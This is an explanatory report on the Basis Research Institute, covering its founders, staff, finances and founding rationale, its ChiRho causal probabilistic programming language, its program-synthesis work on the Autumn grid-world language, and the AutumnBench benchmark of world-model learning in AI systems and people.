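# The founders and researchers of Basis Research Institute

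## Who founded Basis, and who works there?

Basis Research Institute (Basis) is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit research organization in New York that studies how reasoning works and writes open-source software to automate it. Zenna Tavares, Eli Bingham and Emily Mackevicius founded it in 2022. Its two goals are to understand and build intelligence, and to help society solve problems that now look intractable. The founders expect work on hard practical problems, in fields such as city planning or cell biology, to reveal gaps in the general theory, and they expect a better theory to make the next problem easier.

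Several records agree on the founding date. Mackevicius's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as co-founder and director from 2022, and a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review that year describes Tavares as a co-founder. The earliest return in ProPublica's *Basis Research Institute*, an online file of the charity's tax returns, covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2022. People confuse the institute with an unrelated company, also called Basis, that sells AI assistants to accountants. For example, the job site Hirebase advertised a research post at the institute under the accounting company's description.

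### Some terms

Most of the staff work on or near the idea that a computer program can represent knowledge about some part of the world. A *probabilistic program* makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. For example, a toy program for one person's trip to work might make the bus late with probability 0.2. The person then reaches the office late with probability 0.9 if the bus is late and 0.1 if it is on time. A thousand runs will produce about 260 late arrivals, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

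*Conditioning* means updating a model's distribution to agree with an observation. Suppose a colleague sees the person walk in late. Late arrivals have a total probability of 0.26, and 0.18 of that comes from runs with a late bus, so the probability that the bus was late rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Whether the bus was late is a *latent state*, because it affects what happens but the colleague indoors cannot observe it directly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey to which all three founders contributed, describes running such programs forward to generate behavior and backward to explain it.

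An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally cause it. Suppose the manager tells the person to come in late that day. The person will be late, but the probability of a late bus stays at 0.2, because a late arrival the manager caused, unlike one merely observed, carries no information about the bus. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. For example, would the person who came in late today have been on time if the bus had been? In a profile of Tavares, the Columbia University Data Science Institute gives another example, in which he uses infection rates to infer how transmissible a disease is and then asks whether other public policies would have lowered those rates.

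*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples. Spreadsheet software does a simple version of this when a user types initials beside two full names and it fills in the rest of the column. A *world model* is an agent's internal model of how its environment works, which it can use to predict and plan. A driver who leaves early because they know which junction clogs when school lets out is using one. Basis often combines the two by building systems that observe an environment, search for a program that explains their observations, and then use that program as the world model.

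### The founders

Tavares earned a doctorate in cognitive science and statistics at MIT and stayed on to research program synthesis as a postdoc with Armando Solar-Lezama. He also collaborated with Joshua Tenenbaum's group, which models human learning with mathematics, simulations and behavioral experiments. Columbia University then hired him as an associate research scientist in data science and the first Innovation Scholar of its Zuckerman Institute, a center for brain research. He described his approach there as "top down". He starts with a causal model of how the parts of a situation affect each other, whereas most machine learning starts with large amounts of data and looks for patterns. "It's not a new idea," he told the Columbia University Data Science Institute, but he thought programming languages, including one he had designed called Omega, could now carry it out.

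Bingham was previously a senior research scientist at Uber AI Labs and co-created Pyro, a widely used probabilistic programming language. He is also a machine learning fellow at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research center, and a January 2026 conference program still lists the Broad as his affiliation. Basis paid him nothing in the first three fiscal years for which ProPublica has records, and $130,825 in the fourth.

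Mackevicius studied mathematics at the University of Chicago, where she also worked in a laboratory on the sense of touch. She did her doctorate in neuroscience at MIT from 2011 to 2018, then became a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia. She studied birds that learn songs, and later birds that remember where they have hidden food. In 2024 she became a senior research scientist at Basis, in addition to her role as director. Since 2023 she has held a National Institutes of Health grant for young scientists moving from a postdoctoral post to independent research. She leads the institute's group on collaborative intelligent systems, which records animals foraging in places including New York City and Arctic Alaska.

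### Staff and advisors

In May 2026 Basis listed thirty people, founders, interns and visitors included. An older version of the same page had thirteen.

Basis employs an unusual number of programming-language researchers for an AI institute. Jack Feser, who works on automated programming for databases, was an assistant professor at Hamilton College before joining Basis. Kiran Gopinathan works on formal verification, which uses computers to prove that software is correct. In *Basis*, a talk at a workshop on languages for inference, Gopinathan (2026) described current machine learning as powerful but often ad hoc, opaque and hard to analyze, and proposed tools from programming languages as a sounder foundation. Basis sponsored the workshop, which included a paper on causal probabilistic programming by Feser, Bingham and researchers from several British universities.

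The main researchers in probabilistic machine learning are Martin Jankowiak, a physicist by training who co-created Pyro with Bingham, and Fritz Obermeyer, who also works on Pyro. Both are part-time. Ria Das works on world models. She is now a doctoral student at MIT and earlier worked there on Autumn, a project about how people discover causes in simple simulated worlds. Yichao Liang, a doctoral student at Cambridge and an intern at Basis, works on agents that act through a body. Ralph Peterson studies animal behavior, currently the collective habits of New York's rats. Rafal Urbaniak, who has a doctorate in logic, works in several fields. He has written on how courts should weigh criminal evidence, builds tools for causal explanation, and published a paper with Mackevicius in 2024 on how birds forage in groups.

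Sam Witty and Raj Agrawal, both research scientists working on causal questions, were on Basis's older staff page but had gone by May 2026. Witty was important in the early years and was the highest-paid person in the returns for 2023 and 2024. He is not among the key employees in the return for 2025, but *Robot Dexterity*, a list of the robotics projects that the British research agency ARIA funds, listed him as part of a Basis team in 2025.

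The institute has five advisors. Solar-Lezama, who runs the Computer-Aided Programming Group at MIT, supervised Tavares's postdoctoral work and Feser's doctorate. He also sits on the Basis board without pay. Tenenbaum, a professor of computational cognitive science at MIT, worked with Tavares, Das and Solar-Lezama on Autumn. Kevin Ellis, an assistant professor at Cornell who studies program synthesis, shares a postdoctoral fellowship with the institute, which Basis advertised as part of MARA, its project on modeling, abstraction and reasoning. The visible link between the founders and the other two advisors is a shared employer. Anthony Philippakis is chief data officer of the Broad Institute, where Bingham has his fellowship. The neuroscientist Rui Costa headed the Zuckerman Institute, where Tavares and Mackevicius both held posts, and Basis describes him as the incoming head of the Allen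 Institute.

### The case for a new kind of organization

In *Blueprints for a Universal Reasoning Machine*, a 2022 talk at the Strange Loop programming conference, Tavares proposed a machine that could express every form of knowledge and automate every form of inference, at any scale and in any field. He argued that theories of probability and causation had matured, languages for expressing them had improved, and deep learning had grown rapidly. He also described the kind of organization that could build such a machine.

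The team made the fuller argument in a founding document that it wrote the same year and published in May 2025. The Chinese writer 范 (2025) reprinted it with a translation in *Basis*. One of the document's sample projects, a robot designer that relies on large language models, looks like a later addition. The team argues that solving one applied problem often teaches a lab very little about the next, and that fields such as compiler design and relational databases overcame this problem by storing what they learned in software. Basis would do the same for reasoning. It would put general principles into code, use the unfinished code on a problem that existing tools cannot handle, improve the code with what it learned, and repeat the process.

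The team says that neither companies nor universities reward this. It argues that researchers in both lack the time, resources or motive to turn results into reusable open-source software, and that when they do take on an applied problem, it is usually to show off a method or meet a business need. The evidence for this is thin. The team's two examples of the approach are its own languages, Pyro and Omega, which both came out of the settings it criticizes, and Pyro became widely used in universities and industry. The founders reply that both languages remain incomplete, largely because of those settings. They may be right, but they offer no comparison that would show it.

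The remedy is an institute without fixed research groups or permanent full-time managers. Any employee can propose a project, a small panel reviews it, and a technical lead runs it until it ends. Staff have long contracts, and their salaries do not depend on any particular grant. The outside problems must require both new ways of organizing knowledge and people through software and some general advance in reasoning technology. Examples include building models of a city that residents can explore themselves, and estimating how a living cell changes over time even though the best instruments usually destroy it at the first measurement.

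All this costs money before it earns any. The founders wrote that the structure would work only if funding for AI research stayed plentiful relative to talent, which they thought likely for three to five years. The tax returns that ProPublica has collected give some idea of how well this has worked.

| Fiscal year ending June | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,999,975 | $53,257 | $2,946,718 |
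| 2023 | $1,374,383 | $1,012,382 | $3,308,719 |
| 2024 | $513,371 | $1,502,453 | $2,319,496 |
| 2025 | $4,745,774 | $2,946,241 | $4,119,999 |

Basis spent nearly three times its income in the third year and got through on the reserve from the first. Income then jumped ninefold.

Basis's funding sources are only partly public, because US charities need not publish their donors' names. In its 2023 tax return, reproduced on the site Intellispect, Basis reports work as a subcontractor for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Impala's *BASIS RESEARCH INSTITUTE* lists $422,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that channels entrepreneurs' donations. A machine-written summary on the same site attributes more than half of the institute's 2025 revenue to a single unnamed funder. ARIA funds the robot designer, R-ADA, through a £94 million program with 26 teams, and lists the project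 as active under Tavares. 范 also counts Renaissance Philanthropy, which raises private money for science, among the institute's partners. DARPA and ARIA both pay for particular projects, so Basis must rely on whatever unrestricted money it has to keep its promise of salaries free of any one funder's wishes.

### What the founders have said about AI safety

The institute's mission statement does not contain the words "safety" or "alignment". Earlier remarks by the founders are related to the subject but not directly about it. At Columbia, Tavares worked on fairness, trustworthiness and explanation in automated decisions, and gave job applications and financial assistance as examples. In the founding document, the founders promise a reasoning engine that groups could use "safely", but they do not define the word.

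Their clearest statement is a chapter on cognitive architectures in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. The three founders wrote it with Karen Schroeder, who manages research operations at Basis, and two academics from Yale and New York University. A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents, updates and acts on what it knows. The chapter criticizes AI developers for keeping whatever scores best on benchmarks, so that their ability to build systems grows faster than their ability to predict how those systems will fail. It argues that engineering a safe system first requires a definition of "safe" that a computer can execute. Humans achieve some of this safety through inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that let them learn from very little evidence. For example, an infant who expects a hidden object to go on existing can explore a room more safely than one who does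 not.

Nobody has written such biases down outside small demonstrations, so the chapter proposes capturing them indirectly, by recording how people behave across many tasks and training three models on the data. A behavioral model would predict what a person does in a given task. A cognitive model would generate a probabilistic program that explains the behavior, and an inference model would compute reasonable conclusions from that program with limited computing power. People could read the program and check each module separately, which would give them natural places to add monitoring and safety constraints.

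The argument began by asking for an explicit definition, but a bias that a network absorbs from data is not one. The cognitive model has to supply that definition afterward, and a program can reproduce someone's behavior without matching what went on in their head. The difficulties in the chapter's own evaluation are mostly practical: the expense of collecting data, the computing power, and the engineering of a new language. The chapter describes the technical risks as mostly independent of one another, with standard remedies. That seems optimistic, because the cognitive model may learn from data that the behavioral model generates.

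Human behavior is also an odd standard of safety. Mineault and colleagues concede in their survey that people wage war and favor their own kind, and they recommend copying only selected traits. But a model that learns from large amounts of human behavior will also pick up the bad traits unless somebody chooses the tasks very carefully. Mineault and colleagues also prefer research that improves safety without drastically raising capability. The founders' chapter aims at systems "qualitatively safer and more capable" than today's, but does not explain how to make them safer without making them too much more capable.

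## How did work on probabilistic programming become ChiRho?

ChiRho is Basis's programming language for causal reasoning. It joins two lines of work that predate the institute. Tavares wanted to reason backward from a program's output to its likely inputs, and later to work out how a run would have gone under other conditions. Bingham was building Pyro, a practical language for large probabilistic models, but it gave little help with such questions.

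### Running programs in reverse

A program usually runs from causes to effects. For example, a graphics program turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. In a 2015 talk, *Probabilistic Programs Which Make (Common) Sense*, Tavares presented a language called Sigma that could also work backward and infer the most probable scene from an image.

Most functions have no unique inverse. The absolute-value function turns both 3 and −3 into 3, so someone who sees only the output cannot tell which number went in. In *Parametric Inverse Simulation* (2016), Tavares and Solar Lezama give the inverse an extra parameter, θ. For absolute value, θ is either +1 or −1, and the inverse of 3 is θ × 3, which gives exactly the two possible inputs. Similarly, if two numbers multiply to 12, the first can be any nonzero θ and the second must be 12/θ. To invert a longer program, the method replaces each step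 with its parametric inverse and runs the steps in reverse order.

Every input found this way is consistent with the output, whereas a computer that guesses scenes at random will almost never reproduce a given photograph. But a consistent input may still be unlikely. Suppose a program picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and an observer learns that the number is below 3. The numbers 1 and 2 are now equally likely. If the inverse has four settings and three of them return 1, choosing a setting at random will give 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. Tavares and Solar Lezama proposed training a neural network to choose the settings so that the answers came out in the right proportions. They only outlined this step and reported no experiments.

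Tavares's 2020 MIT thesis, *Imaginative reasoning in probabilistic programs*, presented parametric inversion alongside a second technique, predicate exchange, which replaces a yes-or-no condition with a score for how close it is to being true. Morejon, a student he co-advised, extended inversion from mathematical functions to code with branches and reused variables in *Parametric Inversion of Programs* (2021), and got it working on a set of sample programs. Tavares's thesis also covered counterfactuals, which soon led to a language designed for them.

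### Omega

Conditioning alone cannot express a counterfactual. Suppose a drug failed at a dose of 1 unit and a doctor wonders whether 2 units would have worked. A program can condition on the failure at 1 unit, but it cannot also condition on the dose having been 2 units, because that is a contradiction. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presented Omega, which adds an intervention operator called `do` to a probabilistic language.

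As an illustration, suppose that the drug works if the dose is at least U, a threshold that differs between patients and is uniform between 0 and 4. A dose of 2 works with probability 1/2. For a patient in whom a dose of 1 has failed, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Condition on the failure. U must exceed 1, so it is now uniform between 1 and 4.
2. Keep the same random causes. The patient still has the same U, so the program does not draw a new one.
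3. Intervene by setting the dose to 2.
4. Run the program again. The drug works if U is between 1 and 2, which is a third of the remaining range.

The answer is 1/3 rather than 1/2 because the failure was evidence of a high threshold. A program that skipped the second step and drew a new U would return 1/2, which is correct for a new patient but not for this one.

Omega can keep the random causes because it treats every random variable as a function of one underlying random draw, which the actual and altered runs share. The intervention also has to affect everything that depends on the altered variable. Most languages compute a quantity once and store the result, so changing one of its inputs later has no effect. Omega stores the formula and evaluates it only when needed, so `do` can change the input first. Programmers could already build counterfactuals by hand, but they had to write another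 version of the model for each one. Tavares and colleagues proved that `do` is more than shorthand for what the language could already express.

In their most elaborate example, an expert witness has one frame of video showing a speeding car about to hit a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind an obstacle. The witness writes a program that simulates the car, the pedestrian and a driver who brakes on seeing someone. The program then draws the scene as an image. Conditioning on the frame and the crash gives a range of plausible speeds and positions. Setting the speed to the legal limit and running the program again shows that the driver would probably still have hit the pedestrian. The paper's case studies demonstrate how much the language can express but do not measure how often its answers are right.

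### Pyro and the reading group

Bingham came to probabilistic programming from the software side. He created Pyro at Uber AI Labs with Jankowiak, Obermeyer and others. Pyro runs on PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, so its models can contain neural networks and learn from large datasets. Pyro also relies on *effect handlers*, pieces of code that wrap around a model and change what its random choices do. One handler might record each choice and another might fix a choice to an observed value, without changing the model itself.

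Pyro had an intervention operator, but Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) showed in *MultiVerse* that users had to combine several Pyro tools themselves to compute counterfactuals. They also showed that the separate stages could not share information that would speed up the calculation. Tavares and colleagues made a similar complaint in the Omega paper, writing that Omega needed "none of the manual hacks".

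By then Tavares was discussing the problem with one of Pyro's creators about once a week. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Structural Causal Inference with Probabilistic Programming*, Witty (2023) thanks a reading group that Bingham organized from 2020. Its other members were Tavares, Witty, Robert Ness, Alex Lew, Jeremy Zucker and James Koppel, second author on the Omega paper. Their discussions led to an introduction to the field, and Witty presented an early version at a probabilistic programming conference in 2021. This introduction appears to be "Causal Probabilistic Programming Without Tears", which Basis recommends as background reading in *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho*, the language's package description.

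### What ChiRho adds to Pyro

Basis's official tutorial, *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, takes its title from the paper and starts from the idea that a probabilistic program can already be a causal model. The order in which the program computes its variables can represent the order in which things happen in the world. ChiRho adds ways to use that information.

The tutorial's example has three variables (stress, smoking and cancer) and deliberately artificial numbers. Half the population is stressed. Stressed people smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Stress raises the risk of cancer by 70 percentage points and smoking raises it by 5. In data from this program, 71% of smokers have cancer but only 24% of nonsmokers do. ChiRho's `do` then rewrites the program so that stress no longer affects who smokes. If everyone smokes, 50% get cancer, compared with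 45% if nobody smokes. Most of the original gap came from stress, which is a *confounder* because it affects both smoking and cancer.

To answer a counterfactual question, ChiRho runs the actual world and one or more altered worlds side by side. The worlds share everything that comes before the intervention, and ChiRho computes everything after it separately for each world. The user conditions the actual world on the data and reads the answer from an altered one. The result is an ordinary Pyro program, so Pyro's existing inference methods work on it. This gives ChiRho the main capability of Omega without Omega's unusual way of evaluating code.

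Witty thinks this bookkeeping sets ChiRho apart. In a podcast interview, *AI Assisted Causal Inference, with Sam Witty* (Andorra, 2025), he gave the example of effects that travel along only one path. Suppose a training course raises people's wages partly through the certificate they get at the end. To find how much the course raises wages apart from the certificate, an analyst has to imagine people taking the course but holding only the certificates they would have had without it. That means using a value from one counterfactual world in another, which is hard to keep track of by hand.

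### A test with numbers

One well-documented use of ChiRho is improving statistical estimates. Statisticians usually estimate a quantity from a large model by fitting the whole model and then using it to calculate that quantity. Small errors throughout the model can add up to a large error in the estimate. Statisticians can correct for this, but they have had to derive the correction separately for each kind of problem, and some derivations take up a whole paper.

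Agrawal, Witty and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions*, automated the derivation with funding from DARPA and released the code in ChiRho. If the model has parameters φ and the quantity of interest is ψ(φ), the correction for an observation x is

∇ψ(φ)ᵀ I(φ)⁻¹ ∇log p_φ(x)

The first factor is how much the quantity changes when the parameters change. The middle factor is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine the parameters. The last is the direction in which the parameters would move to fit x better. ChiRho estimates the first two factors by simulation. The user fits the model on half the data, averages the correction over the other half, and adds the average to the first estimate.

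The team tried this on a classic problem in finance, choosing the mix of 25 assets with the lowest volatility. Over 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, the typical error in the weights fell from 0.14 to 0.08, and a measure of the portfolio's excess volatility fell from 2.60 to 1.86. These are good results, but the simulated returns came from the same family of distributions that the model assumed, and real returns might not. The team also compared its method only with the uncorrected estimate, not with the specialized methods that investors use. In a second test, closer to ChiRho's main purpose, the team estimated the effect of a treatment from 500 simulated cases with 200 confounders. The best corrected method did over 30% better than the uncorrected one.

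### Explaining a single outcome

Urbaniak, who is also a philosophy professor in Gdańsk, uses ChiRho to explain why a particular event happened. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her because of her gender, without checking her credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have rejected her for bad credit, and if her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. A simple test that changes one factor at a time therefore finds no cause. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, tends to assign about equal blame to gender and credit.

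Philosophers have a better test, called actual causality, which changes one factor while holding some of the other facts fixed. Alice never failed a credit check, so the test holds that fact fixed and changes her gender, and she gets the loan. But someone has to search for the right facts to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the model. Urbaniak and colleagues sample the combinations at random and average the results. For each factor, they estimate whether changing it would change the outcome and whether leaving it alone would preserve the outcome.

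The average gives a degree of responsibility instead of a yes or no. For example, suppose one person drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. Another drops one far away, where it sets fire to a squirrel's tail, and the squirrel then runs to the pump. Actual causality treats both people as causes of the fire. The new method can give the second person a lower score because the chain of events was improbable.

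The method agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a small synthetic model, and it kept working on models too large for an exhaustive search. Sampling can miss an important combination if it is rare, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as searching every combination. The paper also covers a house-valuation model that is already in use and was trained on millions of data points. The method assumes the causal model is correct, so if the model is wrong, the explanation may be too.

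### What data cannot settle

This dependence on assumptions is ChiRho's most important limit. Suppose that, in the drug example, patients have no fixed threshold and a dose of d works with probability d/4 each time. A dose of 2 still works half the time, and any trial that gives each patient one dose will produce the same results under both models, however many patients take part. But for the patient in whom a dose of 1 failed, the probability that a dose of 2 would have worked is 1/2 instead of 1/3, because the failure was due to chance and gives no information about the patient. ChiRho will return either answer, depending on which model the user programmed.

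Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value under the assumptions made. In its documentation, Basis repeats the computer scientist Judea Pearl's warning that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption, and presents ChiRho as a way to write those assumptions down.

A user who is unsure of the assumptions can write several programs and give each a probability. The tutorial does this with two programs at even odds, one in which smoking causes cancer and another in which cancer causes smoking. About half of the simulations then show no effect of smoking. This is a sensible way to express doubt, but more observations of stress, smoking and cancer cannot settle which program is right, because either can reproduce any pattern in them. The final odds will depend heavily on the odds the user started with.

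The tutorial says that ChiRho has no automated check for identifiability and no tools for judging whether the assumptions are valid. It names two possible checks for future versions. One, from Witty's thesis, searches for rival causal models that fit the data about equally well but give different answers.

The institute's projects on living cells and on city models face the same limit. Nobody can measure a destroyed cell a second time, just as nobody can give a patient two different first doses. In *Our work*, Basis plans to combine experiments, reference data and known biological signals to "partially identify" the missing measurement, or narrow it to a range. Residents exploring a city model would need to be able to question its causal assumptions as well as its forecasts, since a disagreement over rezoning may be about those assumptions. *Our work* gives aims for both projects but no results.

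### ChiRho in 2026

The most recent work on ChiRho itself is *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, a January 2026 workshop paper by Wang, Stein and colleagues, including Bingham and Feser, which rebuilt the core of ChiRho in the language Haskell. ChiRho's causal features had become entangled with Pyro's effect handlers and with the way PyTorch stores numbers, and the new version uses neither. The new version also marks the places in a model where interventions may happen, so that the computer can check for some mistakes before the program runs.

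The paper's example is a car that needs both fuel and a working battery. It has fuel with probability 0.8 and a good battery with probability 0.9. One morning it does not start. If someone had filled the tank the night before, it would have started only if the battery was good. Given that the car did not start, the probability of a good battery is (0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 9/14, or about 64%. The program gets the same answer by using the same battery state in the actual and counterfactual worlds and adding fuel only in the counterfactual one. Wang and colleagues leave identifiability as a separate problem.

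The abstract of Gopinathan's talk for the institute at the same workshop, LAFI 2026, lists probabilistic programming and algebraic effects (the theory behind effect handlers) among its tools but does not mention ChiRho.

It is unclear how actively Basis still develops ChiRho. Basis was changing the code in May 2025, and Urbaniak and colleagues were using the language in September 2026. But Witty, one of ChiRho's main developers, had left by July 2025 to run a consulting firm, Sorbus AI. The packaged version is only 0.3.0, and Basis calls the language experimental. Basis's GitHub page also lists other libraries, including effectful, a general tool for effect handlers, and dynestyx, which models systems that change over time. ChiRho has a module for such systems too, so Basis may have shifted some of its effort from ChiRho to these libraries.

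## How did work on program synthesis become a test of world models?

ChiRho answers causal questions about a program that somebody has already written. Tavares began another line of research before Basis existed, with the aim of having a computer write the program itself after observing how something behaves. The first result was software that recovered the rules of small video games from recordings. By 2025 the work had also produced a test of how well AI systems can discover such rules by playing.

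### Recovering a game from a recording

*Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) introduced Autumn, a domain-specific language for small grid worlds, and AutumnSynth, an algorithm that writes Autumn programs. An Autumn program sets up the grid, defines the objects on it, gives each object a default behavior, and lists rules of the form "on this event, make this change". The rules run in order, so a later rule can override an earlier one. The program can also store values that never appear on the grid.

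The paper's main example is a simplified Mario game. The player moves Mario, a red cell, with the arrow keys and collects gold coins. A click fires a bullet, but each bullet costs a coin, and the grid never shows how many coins Mario has.

AutumnSynth starts with a recording of every frame, click and key press, plus a library of possible movements and changes. It groups colored cells into objects and matches each object to the nearest similar one in the next frame. Then it lists the changes from the library that could account for each movement, and looks for a condition that was true exactly when each change happened. If Mario moves left at steps 1, 4 and 5, and the player pressed the left arrow only at those steps, the algorithm adds a rule that pressing left moves Mario left.

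This fails for the bullets, which appear at steps 32, 41 and 57 of the recording. Every bullet comes with a click, but other clicks do nothing, and no event on the visible grid distinguishes the two cases. AutumnSynth therefore adds a latent variable that takes one set of values at the clicks that produce a bullet and another set at the clicks that don't. It then searches for events that could switch the variable between these sets at the right times. The resulting variable, which in effect counts coins, starts at 0 and allows a bullet when it equals 1 or 2.

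The counter stops at 2 because the player in the recording never held more than two coins at once, although the game contains three. A program that counted to 3 would fit the recording equally well. ChiRho's users face the same problem when two causal models fit their data, but here a player could find out which program is right by collecting all three coins and shooting. AutumnSynth cannot do that because it works only from a recording of someone else's play.

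The algorithm recovered 27 of the 30 programs in the team's own suite and 21 of 27 games from a third-party collection. The second result is more convincing, because those games were not written in Autumn and often include chance events. The team still supplied the library of possible changes, and the methods for recognizing objects are simple and suit colored grids. *Autumn* (2023), Basis' article about the project, gives the time limit as 24 hours and names an important next step, active learning, in which the system would choose its own actions and use them to improve its model.

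### Finding a rule or guessing the answer

Tavares also worked with Kevin Ellis's group at Cornell on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to do this. *Induction* means finding a program that reproduces the examples and running it on the new grid. *Transduction* means predicting the answer directly, without stating a rule. The team trained the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each approach. People wrote 100 programs, later 160, and a larger language model recombined them into as many as 400,000 new puzzles for training.

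The two versions solved mostly different puzzles, even when the team retrained them from different random starting points. Induction was better at counting and at combining several steps. Transduction was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Induction also has a built-in check, since a program that fails on the examples must be wrong, but about 9% of the programs that fit the examples still gave a wrong answer. The team's combined system tried induction first and used transduction only if no program fit.

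The combination solved 56.75% of the public validation puzzles, compared with 38% for the best induction model and 43% for the best transduction model. The average person solved 60.2% and the best people about 98%. A version that used less compute scored 19% on the competition's private test. By 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC's harder second version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

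Basis had a modest part in this project. Tavares gave high-level advice, and he and two colleagues at the institute helped analyze the transduction model. The conference version by Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) lists no Basis authors and refers readers to an updated paper with better results and more authors. Das and colleagues had made Autumn a small language partly to keep the search for programs manageable. Li and colleagues think that restricted languages inevitably exclude programs that might be needed, so they used Python with a library of helpful functions. Their system also depended on people for its knowledge, which came from the handwritten programs, and it did not improve by solving new puzzles.

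Ellis and Tavares discussed these ideas in April 2025 on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise*. They want AI to learn from a little information by trying things out, as people do, and not only from huge amounts of data. They also favor combining explicit rules with intuitive guesses.

Basis is trying to build such systems through Project MARA (Modeling, Abstraction, and Reasoning Agents). It also wants these systems to construct the languages in which they write their programs, which would remove some of the manual work in Autumn. In a job advertisement for MARA, *Research Scientist, World Models*, the institute wrote that current AI systems struggle to discover world models, and that researchers are unsure what exactly counts as a world model or how to detect one.

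### AutumnBench

Archana Warrier led the institute's work on detection. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a cook in a familiar kitchen, who can guess when the food in a covered pot will be ready, notice that somebody has moved the knives, and plan a meal. A test of one of these abilities may miss the others, so the team proposed WorldTest, a general procedure in which an agent first explores an environment and then answers different kinds of questions about it. The team scores only what the agent does, without inspecting its internal model, so people and AI systems can take the same test.

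AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 worlds written in Autumn. They include Atari-like games, growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. In the first phase there is no goal and no reward. The agent can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, for as long as it likes. It knows which type of test will follow but not the particular question. Each world has three tests, which makes 129 tasks:

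- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden toward the end, and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes while the agent is playing, and the agent has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer more than one step early earns nothing. In worlds with chance events, the correct answer is the first moment at which the original rules could not have produced what appeared on the grid.
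- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without using the reset button.

The team tested 517 people recruited online and five AI models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. The human baseline was 90.2%, and people beat the original five models on every type of task.

| Model | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
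| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The 2025 scores look even worse when compared with chance. Guessing gives about 17% on masked frames. On planning, an agent that pressed buttons at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 40% of the time, more often than any of the five original models. However, the models were allowed to stop early, so some may have failed because they stopped too soon rather than because their world models were wrong.

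People also explored differently from the models. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and waiting another eighth. The two combined made up no more than 7% of any model's, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to see what difference changing one thing makes. The models did this much less. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets to test hypotheses, but say that further experiments would be needed to show a causal link.

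One of Claude 4 Sonnet's attempts went wrong in a world with a single blue cell. The model pressed arrow keys, saw the cell move, and concluded that the keys controlled it in a strange, partly reversed way. Its exploration notes record no attempt to wait and see whether the cell moved on its own. In the test recording, the cell moved when nobody had pressed anything.

People outscored the models, but the size of the gap is less certain. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the reported human score is the 80th percentile among them, which the team chose because some participants made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, this gives humans full marks even if only about five of the twenty succeed. Each model had one run per problem, to save money, so a bad attempt counted in full. The format also differed, since people watched a colored grid in real time while the models read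 lists of color names. Scores also depended on the prompt. On a subset of eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with one alternative. Comparing the typical person with a model's typical run would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

### What newer models have changed

Claude Opus 4.6 raised AutumnBench's best AI score by about 12 points, but it was no better than o3 at detecting changes. AI scores rose much more on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC, which replaces static puzzles with unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In ARC Prize's earlier 2026 analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 0.5%. One common failure, which ARC Prize labeled "True Local Effect, False World Model", sounds much like the case of the blue cell.

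In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with software that kept only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure.

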